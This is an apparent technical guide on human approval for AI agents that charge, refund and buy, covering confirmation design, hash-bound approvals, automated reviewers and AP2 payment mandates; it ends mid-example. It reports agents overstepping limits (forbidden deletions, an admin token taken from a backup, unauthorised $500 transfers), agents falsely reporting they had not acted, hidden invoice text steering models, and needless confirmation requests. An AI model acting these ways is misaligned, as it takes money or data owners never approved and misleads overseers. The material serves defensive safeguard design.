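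One permission can cover many actions and still limit each of them. Suppose the business bills 100 customers at the end of the month for a total of $6,200. A `payments` scope would let the agent charge anyone any amount, and 100 separate permissions would take the owner an hour to approve. A single permission could list the 100 invoices, limit each charge to the invoice's balance and expire that evening. The agent could then charge all 100 customers, and the most it could wrongly collect from them would be $6,200. The owner would still have to read the list carefully enough to notice an invoice that shouldn't be there.

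## Confirmation: when a person approves a request before it is sent

With confirmation, the harness holds one finished request, such as the $49 charge to Dana, and sends it only if a person approves it. Authorisation is broader because it covers what the agent may do in general. For example, when an owner approves a list of 100 invoices, the agent may act on them until the evening.

An agent often needs both permission limits and confirmation. The service will refuse a refund that the agent's token doesn't allow, even if the owner has clicked "approve". But a token that allows charges also allows a charge to the wrong Dana, and a person who sees her name before the request is sent may be the last one able to stop it.

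### Three places to put the question

A developer can let the model decide when to ask for approval. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in 2025 to use websites through a browser, worked this way. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces its instructions, which required it to ask before the last step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before intermediate steps, such as putting an item in a cart. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow both the company's own policy on high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that each developer can adjust.

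Alternatively, the harness can require approval for certain calls every time. The developer puts `create_charge` on a list, and whenever the model writes that call, ordinary code pauses it and shows the owner an approval prompt.

The third place to ask for approval is the service. The payment service could respond to the charge request with a "pending" status, send the details to the owner's phone, and charge the card only after the owner approves there.

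| What goes wrong | The model decides to ask | The harness stops the call | The service demands a second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks that the action needs approval | No question | Question | Question |
| Hidden text in an invoice persuades the model not to ask | No question | Question | Question |
| The model writes a script that contacts the service directly | No question | No question, unless the network blocks the script | Question |
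| A thief uses a copy of the token | No question | No question | Question |

The service's check still works in the most failures, but few businesses can choose it because the service has to offer it. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway's API did not require a second step. The check also fails if the agent can complete it, so a code sent by email offers little protection from an agent that reads the owner's mailbox.

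*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave coding agents a file of rules and, in some runs, placed a gate outside the model that refused certain destructive requests. In 5 of 90 steps with the gate, an agent tried a forbidden request, and the gate stopped every attempt. One agent, running a DeepSeek model, was refused seven times while trying to purge a calendar. It had also tried an administrator's token from a backup file. Without the gate, and with neutral instructions, agents made forbidden requests in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers are small, and the study's own tests were inconclusive, but the DeepSeek agent's persistence illustrates why a refusal should not depend on the model's cooperation.

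If the agent or a stranger's files can change the harness's list of calls that need approval, the check can disappear without the owner noticing. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file cannot switch off the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the file contains a setting to do so, the session starts in the mode that asks about each action.

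### What the approval has to cover

Suppose the model writes the question itself, "Charge Dana $49 for invoice 1042?", and the owner approves. The harness notes that the owner has approved `create_charge`. It then sends this:

```json
{"customer":"cus_318","amount":9400,"currency":"usd","invoice":"1042"}
```

A person approved a $49 payment to one Dana, but the request sends $94 to another. This could happen in several ways. The service may have rejected the first attempt, and the model then changed the wrong field while trying to fix the error. The model may have changed the amount after reading a note between the approval and the request. Or the call may have contained 9400 cents from the start, while the model's summary showed $49.

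To close the gap, the harness has to show the owner the request it will really send, and then send exactly that:

1. The model writes the tool call. The harness checks it against the accounts, builds the complete request with its idempotency key, and stores it.
2. The harness calculates a hash of the stored request. Any change to the request would change the hash.
3. Ordinary code turns the stored request into a question. It looks up `cus_207` and displays "Dana Reyes", converts 4900 cents to $49.00, and lists any other field, such as a tip.
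4. If the owner approves, the harness saves the approval with the hash and an expiry time.
5. Just before sending, the harness calculates the hash again. If it differs, the approval is void and the owner has to see the new request.

The saved approval might look like this:

```json
{"request_hash": "9f2c41d7",
 "shown": "Charge Dana Reyes (cus_207) $49.00 for invoice 1042",
 "idempotency_key": "8b1f6c0e-52d7-4a39-9c1e-0d7a4f2e6b35",
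 "approved_at": "2026-10-05T10:04:31Z",
 "expires_at": "2026-10-05T10:14:31Z"}
```

(A real hash is longer.) Here is how the harness would treat various changes after the approval:

| What changes | Result |
|---|---|
| The amount becomes 9400 | The hash differs, so the harness asks again |
| The customer becomes `cus_318` | The hash differs, so the harness asks again |
| The first attempt times out and the harness resends it | The request and key are the same, so the approval still holds |
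| The model asks for a second, identical charge | The new charge needs a new key, so the hash differs and the harness asks again |
| The model rewrites the call with its fields in another order | The harness ignores the new text and sends the stored request |

The idempotency key has to be part of the hashed data. Without it, one approval could cover any number of $49 charges to Dana.

Some requests depend on facts outside the payload. With the simpler tool `charge_invoice`, whose only argument is `1042`, the amount comes from the accounts. If someone changes the invoice from $49 to $94 after the owner approves it, the payload and its hash stay the same. The approval therefore has to include the customer and total the owner saw, and the harness has to check them against the accounts before it sends the request.

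The problem is worse for commands that run code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make`, which a programmer uses to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command removes the temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. A person who approves the text of the command has therefore not approved a particular result. The harness has to show the command's effects as well as its text, for example by first running it on a copy of the project.

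### A rule for when to ask

Asking about every request would be safe only if people had unlimited time and attention. A simple rule is to ask when the expected loss is greater than the cost of the interruption:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the request is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and C is the cost of asking. The rule assumes that the person notices every mistake. If the person notices only a fraction q of them, the rule becomes p × L × q > C.

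The table uses an error rate of 1% and counts the whole sum as lost. An ordinary question takes two minutes of the owner's time, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. Reading a list of 200 charges takes ten minutes and costs $5. In the last column, the owner notices only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate from an experiment described below.

| Action | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Ask, if the owner notices every mistake? | Ask, if the owner notices 13.6%? |
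|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $49 charge | $0.49 | $1 | No | No (prevents $0.07) |
| One $4,900 transfer | $49 | $1 | Yes | Yes (prevents $6.66) |
| 200 charges of $5, one question each | $10 | $200 | No | No (prevents $1.36) |
| 200 charges of $5, one question with a list | $10 | $5 | Yes | No (prevents $1.36) |

The transfer is an easy case, since even a careless reader makes the question worthwhile. The other answers depend on the assumptions.

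The error rate, p, is the hardest number to know. For the $49 charge, whether to ask depends on whether p exceeds 1/49, or about 2%. The best published figure for an agent doing everyday tasks is old. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, before adding safeguards, the company ran Operator's model on 100 tasks such as purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed 8 of them within minutes. The other 5 were worse and included an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food order and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. Five errors in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11%, so even for that model the result is too imprecise to determine whether to ask about a $49 charge.

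A business can do better by estimating p from the details of each request instead of using one average. If the customer, amount and invoice all match the accounts, an error is unlikely. If the payee is new, or the account number has changed since the last payment, error or fraud is much more likely, and the owner should see the request even if the sum is small.

The loss can also differ from the amount. A refund makes up for most of a mistaken card charge, so the $49 overstates the damage, though an angry customer may cost more than the charge. The formula understates the damage when the loss is irreversible. If a business has $6,000 in the bank and owes wages on Friday, losing $4,900 could put it out of business. The formula treats a 1% chance of that loss as equal to a certain loss of $49, but a sensible owner would consider the 1% chance worse. The harness should always ask for approval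 when the business could not absorb the loss, or when a request would delete data that has no separate backup, whatever the formula gives.

A rule that checks one request at a time can also miss many small errors. A thousand $49 charges have a total expected loss of $490, yet none of them would trigger a question. An attacker who knew the threshold could split a $4,900 theft into 100 payments of $49. The harness can prevent this by tracking the total sent to each payee and the total expected loss of all actions since the owner last looked.

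How easily the owner can catch errors also depends on how they arise. If each of the 200 charges has its own 1% chance of being wrong, the owner can expect two bad charges, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If there is instead a 1% chance that the agent mixed up dollars and cents in the whole batch, the expected number is still two, but all 200 charges would be wrong together. The owner would easily notice the dollars-and-cents mistake, because the list would show a total of $10 or $100,000 instead of $1,000. Finding two wrong names among 200 is much harder, and ordinary code that compares the list with the accounts would do it better.

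### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI has published the most figures on agents that decide when to ask for confirmation. Its main test for Operator had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. It measured recall, the share of actions needing confirmation for which the model asked. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test when it moved Operator to its o3 model in May of that year. In July 2025, it published results for Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent. The figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 come from the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6.

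| Agent or model | Asked when it should, in general | Asked before financial transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o (January 2025) | 92% | Not reported |
| Operator with o3 (May 2025) | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 100% |

The general rate has barely changed in 18 months. In the July 2025 document, the two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1%, slightly less than they had before, so small differences mean little. OpenAI believes the 91% for ChatGPT agent is too low because many of the recorded failures were scoring errors.

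The model asked more reliably before payments, but at a rate of 98% it still sends one payment in 50 without asking. A harness can stop every `create_charge` call that passes through it. Code can recognise these calls so easily that there is little reason to leave the job to a model, unless the agent works through ordinary web pages, where a payment is a click on a button and code can't easily tell it from other clicks.

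These tests also don't count unnecessary questions, so a model that asked before every action would score 100%. In its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI listed unnecessary requests for confirmation among the unwanted behaviours it measures. In its guide for developers who use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that the model is more likely to ask questions than they may expect, and that it can stop when a user wanted it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

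### Agents that should have stopped

It is harder to notice that something is wrong with a particular request than to recognise its type. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated services. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other the researchers changed one detail so that it should refuse or ask, for instance by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

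None of the 17 models passed 60% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action, but held back in only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. They passed 67% of the pairs in which a necessary tool was missing, but only 28% of those in which two sources disagreed. Dana's case would belong to the second group if the owner typed $49 and the invoice showed $94.

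The models were no more careful in tasks with real effects, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They held back correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then reported that it had not.

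Each model did each task only once, and software generated the tasks and services, though three human reviewers each found at least 94% of a sample well designed. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra, which is more ready to ask and so might score higher. The results still give developers a good reason not to rely on the agent to decide when to ask. If the harness's check against the accounts finds a mismatch, the harness itself should ask the owner.

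### Whether people read what they approve

The main objection to confirmation is that frequent questions train people to click "yes", and figures from Claude Code support this. Before Anthropic added automated review, Claude Code asked for the user's approval to edit files, run commands or read outside its starting folder (*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

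People who read every request carefully will still approve 97 of 100 if 97 are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that they have stopped reading. To test this more directly, Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for a coding job. At one point in each session, the company replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests.

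The experiment probably overstates how careless people are. The testers worked on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automated alternative. But the drop from 17% to 5% happened under the same conditions and fits the objection well.

OpenAI's estimate that the risk from Operator's mistakes fell by about 90%, primarily through confirmations, looks optimistic beside these figures. The model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so a 90% reduction is possible only if users spot nearly every mistake they see. If they spotted 13.6%, confirmations would prevent 0.92 × 0.136, or about 13%, of the mistakes. The true figure for shopping may well be between 13% and 90%, because most people can recognize a wrong pair of shoes more easily than a wrong command.

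People also turn off permission prompts, so a harness that prompts too often can end up with no confirmation step at all. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

People may pay more attention when they are asked to approve fewer, larger requests. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of single requests. This shows that people who approve nearly everything in one format will reject more in another, but the gap does not measure safety, since some of the rejections must have been about taste rather than danger.

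### Tiers of risk and spending limits

One reply to the objection is to sort requests by risk and keep the questions for the top. Claude Code now lets the agent read files without any check, and edit files inside the project folder because the user can reverse those edits. Operator had a tier above confirmation as well. OpenAI trained it to refuse some tasks altogether, such as buying stocks, and it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in an artificial test set. For the bookkeeping agent, the tiers could be:

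| Request | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Read invoices and customers | Send without asking |
| Charge a customer up to $500 for a matching, unpaid invoice | Send without asking, within a daily limit of $2,000 |
| Issue a refund, or charge without an invoice | Ask |
| Pay a new supplier, a changed account or any sum over $500 | Ask, after someone has checked the account by phone |
| Delete customer records | Refuse, and leave it to a person |

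The charge to Dana falls in the second row and needs no approval, which is consistent with the calculation. This is acceptable because the daily limit in the earlier proxy rules caps the loss. A closed environment similarly limits the damage from commands, so Claude Code asks for approval less often when it works inside one.

A request's tier has to depend on facts that code can verify. If the model chose the tier, a hidden instruction could lead it to present a new account as an old one.

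### Automated review

Another approach is to have a second model review each action, which Claude Code calls auto mode. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a later version that starts in auto mode on every plan.

The reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no on each action, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines that action again with step-by-step reasoning. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session,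 the harness prompts the user.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. How many dangerous actions it misses depends heavily on the test:

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Dangerous actions it let through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the reviewer | 7% |
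| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

All but the last figure come from Anthropic; the last comes from an outside test summarised in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the risky actions in that test were edits to project files, which the reviewer never sees. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could be between about 8% and 30%.

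Judging a command is harder when the answer depends on what the user meant than when the command looks dangerous by itself. Anthropic examined the misses among the 52 cases and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but overestimated what the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history, and approval of one action does not cover the next action of the same kind. Likewise, the owner's approval of last month's $49 charge does not cover this month's. For payments, a stored approval with a hash establishes exactly which charge the owner approved, so a model doesn't have to infer it.

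The automated reviewer caught 937 of the experiment's 1,053 commands, and the testers caught 143. The testers refused only 6 that the reviewer had allowed, so adding them would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a strong argument for automated review of routine commands, but a weaker one for payments, because the owner might notice that `cus_318` is the wrong Dana, while an automated reviewer can't detect that from the tool call.

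Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Other results show how much the underlying model contributes to safety. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off, so there was almost nothing left for automated review to block. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, automated review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Tenten, a developer site, reports a similar pattern in an internal OpenAI test of unintended behaviour, where review reduced the rate from 22.0% to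 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Reviewing effects instead of text

Wu and colleagues built a reviewer called Caper for commands whose text doesn't reveal what they do. Caper saves the state of a closed environment, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which hosts it tries to contact. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model allows the command, the harness keeps the result; otherwise, the harness restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

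The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On 682 tasks that could lead to harm such as a leaked password, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and between 14.8% and 21.2% with the others. They also wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that secretly destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless version that uses the same command. The rates of harm were 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. Reviewers that relied on the command's text tended to treat both versions alike, since it was identical.

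Wu and colleagues designed the second test around the weakness that Caper addresses and ran each task only once, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. Caper also can't show what a charge would do. With the network off, it can record that a script tried to contact the payment service, but not what the result would have been. An equivalent preview for payments would be a dry run by the service itself.

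### Delay with a chance to cancel

The harness can also treat silence as approval. It sends the owner a notice, holds the request for a set time, and then goes ahead unless the owner cancels. For the 200 small charges, it could send a summary at noon and charge the cards at six. The owner can read the summary at a convenient moment, which is less disruptive than a question that stops the agent's work.

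Delay is a weaker check than confirmation in one respect, because an owner who never opens the notice has in effect approved everything in it. It suits actions that are moderately risky and not urgent, and it works best when the notice starts with whatever is unusual, such as the three customers whose charges differ from last month's. A $4,900 transfer to a new supplier should not go through unless the owner approves it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its own product, and still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

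## Payments: proving that the user agreed

When an owner approves a charge, the harness records the approval in the business's own files, so the business can rely on it. A shop or bank involved in the payment can't rely on that record, because whoever runs the agent could have written it after the charge.

Suppose Dana now has an agent of her own and asks it to buy running shoes. The shop receives an order and a valid way to charge her card. The order would look the same if the agent had misread her request, or if hidden text on a web page had led it to buy something she never wanted. Her bank receives even less, usually just the amount, the shop and the card. An access token with ordinary OAuth scopes shows only that the agent may make payments, so it can't prove that Dana wanted this one.

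### The European rule for human payers

European payment law dealt with part of this problem before agents existed. Since 2019, EU rules have required dynamic linking for most online payments. The payer has to see the amount and the payee, and the approval produces a code that works only for that amount and payee. If malware changes an €89 payment to €890 or substitutes another payee, the code no longer matches and the bank has to refuse the payment.

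Dynamic linking doesn't cover what the payer is buying, so the code would also be valid for the wrong shoes at the same price. It also works best when the payer is present. If Dana wants her agent to buy as soon as the price falls, she may be asleep when the final amount is known.

### Mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, is meant to fill both gaps with mandates. A mandate is a signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or pay. Software signs it by combining the text with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. If someone changes one character of the text, the check fails.

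Version 0.2 appeared in April 2026. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. This version has two kinds of mandate:

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The goods | The money |
| Closed form | One final order | One exact payment |
| Open form | Limits on products and shops | Limits on the amount, payee, card or date |
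| Who checks it | The shop | The credential provider, the card network if one takes part, and the payment processor |
| Who signs the receipt | The shop | The payment processor |

The credential provider is the company that supplies the means of payment, such as Dana's digital wallet. Another role is the trusted surface, a screen where Dana reads and approves a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model to run this screen and requires ordinary code to carry out every check. One company may fill several roles.

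Many descriptions of AP2 still use the names from version 0.1. In April 2026, AP2's own website listed an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. The old names correspond roughly to the new ones:

| Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Intent Mandate (conditions for a purchase in the user's absence) | Open Checkout Mandate and open Payment Mandate |
| Cart Mandate (approval of a specific cart) | Closed Checkout Mandate |
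| Payment Mandate (notice to the card network that an agent is involved) | Payment Mandate, which now authorises the payment itself |

### A purchase that Dana approves at checkout

Dana's agent finds a pair of shoes for $89 at a shop called Harbor Running. The steps below follow AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The shop writes out the final order and signs it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and puts the hash of the signed order in each.
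3. The trusted surface shows Dana the shoes, the shop and the total. She approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token for this payment.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with its own order.
6. The shop passes the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment.
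7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

In simplified form, without the signatures, the two mandates look like this:

```json
{"type": "mandate.checkout.1",
 "checkout": {"order_id": "ord_77", "merchant": "Harbor Running",
   "items": [{"id": "HR-2209", "title": "Road Runner, women's 9",
              "quantity": 1}],
   "total": 8900, "currency": "USD"},
 "checkout_hash": "7c1e90ab"}
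```

```json
{"type": "mandate.payment.1",
 "transaction_id": "7c1e90ab",
 "payee": "Harbor Running",
 "payment_amount": {"amount": 8900, "currency": "USD"},
 "payment_instrument": "Card ending 4242"}
```

The hash `7c1e90ab` (a real one is longer) ties the payment to the order. If a thief copies the Payment Mandate and tries to use it to buy a television, the check will fail because the television order has a different hash. The harness in the previous section used a hash in the same way, but here the signatures also let outsiders check the approval.

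The payment companies can therefore link the payment to an order without seeing what Dana bought. AP2 requires the shop to use a kind of signature that contains a random element, so that two identical orders have different hashes. This prevents the companies from guessing the contents by hashing likely orders.

### A purchase made later, within limits

Now suppose Dana types "running shoes, size 9, at most $100" and leaves. No order exists yet, so she approves open mandates. The agent drafts this one for the goods:

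```json
{"type": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   {"type": "checkout.line_items", "items": [
     {"id": "line_1", "quantity": 1, "acceptable_items": [
       {"id": "HR-2209", "title": "Road Runner, women's 9"},
       {"id": "SS-718", "title": "Trail Light, women's 9"}]}]},
   {"type": "checkout.allowed_merchants", "allowed": [
     {"id": "m_12", "name": "Harbor Running"},
     {"id": "m_40", "name": "Summit Sports"}]}],
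 "agent_key": "AGENT_PUBLIC_KEY",
 "expires": "2026-11-30T23:59:59Z"}
```

And this one for the money:

```json
{"type": "mandate.payment.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 10000},
   {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": [
     {"id": "m_12", "name": "Harbor Running"},
     {"id": "m_40", "name": "Summit Sports"}]},
   {"type": "payment.reference",
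    "conditional_transaction_id": "b83f02d6"}],
 "agent_key": "AGENT_PUBLIC_KEY",
 "expires": "2026-11-30T23:59:59Z"}
```

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* doesn't include the phrase "running shoes." An item qualifies only if its identifier is on the approved list, so the agent has to choose specific products that fit Dana's request before she signs. If a better shoe comes out next week, the agent can't buy it without asking her again. Developers can define new types of constraints, but anyone who receives a mandate with a constraint they don't recognize has to treat that constraint as unmet.

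Three days later, Harbor Running cuts the price of the Road Runner from $120 to $94. The agent obtains a signed order and drafts closed mandates for it. This time it signs them with its own key, whose public half is in the open mandates, and sends the open and closed mandates together. The credential provider checks that 9400 is no more than 10000, that the shop is on the list, and that the right agent signed. The shop checks the item and the quantity. If either can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return the error `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent can ask Dana to approve the final order herself.

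The agent can hide the parts of a mandate that a recipient doesn't need. Harbor Running can check its own name and product without learning which other shop and shoe Dana would accept. The shop should not learn her $100 limit either, because it could then price the shoes at $99. To keep the limit from the shop, AP2 sends the Payment Mandate to the payment companies. In its example flow, however, the shop forwards a token that contains the Payment Mandates, so the limit stays private only if the credential provider encrypts them.

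AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task. The example in AP2's *Agent Authorization* lasts one hour, but a mandate for a task like waiting for a sale could need to last weeks. Dana may well forget such a mandate, so the agent's provider should show her a list of active mandates and let her cancel them.

### What the signatures can and can't catch

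| What goes wrong | Do the checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| The shop adds $20 after Dana approves the order | Yes, the amount no longer matches the Payment Mandate |
| The agent tries to pay $140 under the $100 limit | Yes |
| The agent puts two pairs in one order | Yes, the mandate allows one |
| The agent pays $94 when the other shop has a suitable pair for $70 | No |
| Hidden text in a listing leads the agent to prefer one of the approved shops | No |
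| Dana wears a men's 9 but approved a list of women's shoes | No |
| The trusted surface shows $89 but signs a mandate for $890 | No |
| The shop sends the wrong shoes | No, but its signed order is evidence of what it promised |

Errors can still happen before anyone signs, or within the limits that Dana set. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits are meant to contain the damage. For Dana, the worst result of a single purchase is one pair of unsuitable shoes for up to $100.

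That works well for limits that code can check, such as a price. AP2's documentation also describes a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. Code can enforce the $1,000 limit, but "close" has no exact meaning until the agent converts it into a list of seats or rows, which the user then has to check.

Mandates can also contain the unit errors described earlier. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the maximum in an amount range to be a whole number of cents, but its short example gives 100.50. Software that read this as cents would refuse anything over about a dollar. AP2 does not state a unit for the total budget for repeated purchases, so a developer who writes 10000 to mean $100 could authorise $10,000 if the credential provider reads the number as dollars. The sample order for a $199 shoe gives the price as 199.0, while the matching Payment Mandate has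 19900. Since AP2 is still at version 0.2, developers should test how each company they work with reads these fields.

### Whose key signs

A valid signature proves that someone used a particular key. Whether that proves Dana's consent depends on who controls the key, and AP2 allows two arrangements.

In one approach, a bank or another outside organization issues Dana a digital credential, and her wallet signs the mandates with the credential's key after she approves them. The shop has to trust the issuer, but it doesn't need a relationship with the company behind her agent.

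In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key. This is simpler because Dana needs no special credential, but the shop has to trust each such company separately. The "user's signature" is then the company's statement that Dana agreed. If the approval screen has a bug, the company can sign a mandate she never saw. The language model must never have access to this key, because the agent could then approve its own purchases.

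For large purchases, the separate credential is stronger evidence of consent because it doesn't come from the company whose agent may have made the mistake.

### One mandate, two orders

An open mandate could also be valid for more than one purchase. Suppose a faulty agent signs an order for $94 at Harbor Running and another for $90 at Summit Sports a second later. Each is under $100, and neither shop can see the other's order, so Dana might pay $184.

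AP2 lets an agent reuse an open mandate only after it receives a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt. Ordinary code that the language model can't override has to enforce this. After a timeout, the agent has no such receipt, so it can't use the mandate at another shop. The earlier rule for retries works the same way.

The rule applies to the agent's side, though, and AP2 allows payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require it. Requiring the credential provider to reject them would be safer, because the provider sees both payment requests and doesn't depend on the agent's software. If Dana wants repeat purchases, she can sign a mandate that allows one a month, up to 12 times, within a total budget. The companies that check the mandate then have to keep count of the purchases.

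### Why JSON needs a standard form before signing

These two lines contain the same data:

```
{"amount":8900,"currency":"USD"}
{ "currency": "USD", "amount": 8900.0 }
```

A program that reads them as JSON will normally treat them as equal, but a signature covers the exact characters. If the shop signs the top line and another company's software later saves the data as the bottom line, the signature check will fail even though nobody has tampered with the order.

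One solution is to convert the data to a standard form before signing it and again before checking the signature. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785, removes optional spaces, sorts the field names and writes each number in one fixed way. Both lines above then become identical to the top one. The scheme keeps the order of lists. It doesn't interpret the data, so 89 dollars and 8900 cents remain different.

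The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping that works with AP2, uses this scheme for mandates because a mandate may pass from the shop to a payment processor and a card network, and someone may need to check it months later in a dispute. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* explains that an ordinary signed request doesn't need the scheme because the recipient checks the original characters straight away.

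AP2 itself mostly encodes the signed JSON as a string instead, and keeps that string unchanged. This avoids conversion errors, but everyone who may need the evidence has to store the original string as well as the data in it.

UCP also guards against a shop or agent that tries to skip the mandates. Once both sides have agreed to use AP2 for an order, neither may return to an ordinary checkout. The shop must reject a final request that has no mandate.

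### Other designs

AP2 asks a lot of shops and payment companies, and other designs ask for less:

| Design | What it ties together | Whom the parties have to trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's approval or limits, the order and the payment | The trusted surface and whoever controls its key | Version 0.2, still in development |
| Intent Intelligence | The customer's approved instructions and a card credential | American Express | Published in October 2026 with no live integrations |
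| One-time virtual card | A spending limit and sometimes a shop | The card issuer | In ordinary use |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | An amount, currency, shop, checkout session and expiry date | The shop's record of the order and the company that issues the token | Specification still changing in September 2026 |
| x402 | A price, a recipient and a signed payment | The software that holds the wallet's key, and often a payment intermediary | In use |

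American Express published Intent Intelligence on 13 October 2026, and ABC Money describes how it works. An API records the customer's instructions, such as the shop and the maximum budget, and the customer approves them. American Express then creates an identifier and a "Proof of Intent Token". The agent uses the token to get a payment credential that stands in for the card number. During the purchase, the identifier and token are used to check that the purchase matches the approved instructions.

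The card issuer therefore learns before the purchase what the customer wanted, not only when she complains. But the design can't make a vague request precise. American Express warns that cardholders may be unable to claim under its related protection scheme if they asked for something like the "best" product. Visa and Mastercard are building their own tools, so a shop may have to support several systems.

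A one-time virtual card works without any changes by the shop. The issuer creates a card number with, say, a $100 limit, and cancels it after one payment. Some issuers can also restrict the number to one shop. If a prompt injection makes the agent reveal the number, a thief can spend at most $100. But the card doesn't record what Dana wanted, so it can't prove that she intended the purchase. Legitimate payments can also fail, for example when a shop ships an order in two parts and charges for each.

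OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets an agent check out through a shop's existing payment system. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shop as keeping the authoritative version of the order. The agent pays with a token restricted to one amount, currency, shop and checkout session. This gives much the same protection as dynamic linking, but also ties the payment to the session. Unlike an AP2 mandate, the token isn't a signed statement of the user's wishes that outsiders can check later.

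### How x402 works

The x402 protocol, which came from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is for small payments between programs. Its name comes from HTTP status 402, "Payment Required". In the example in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), an agent requests a weather forecast and the server quotes a price:

```
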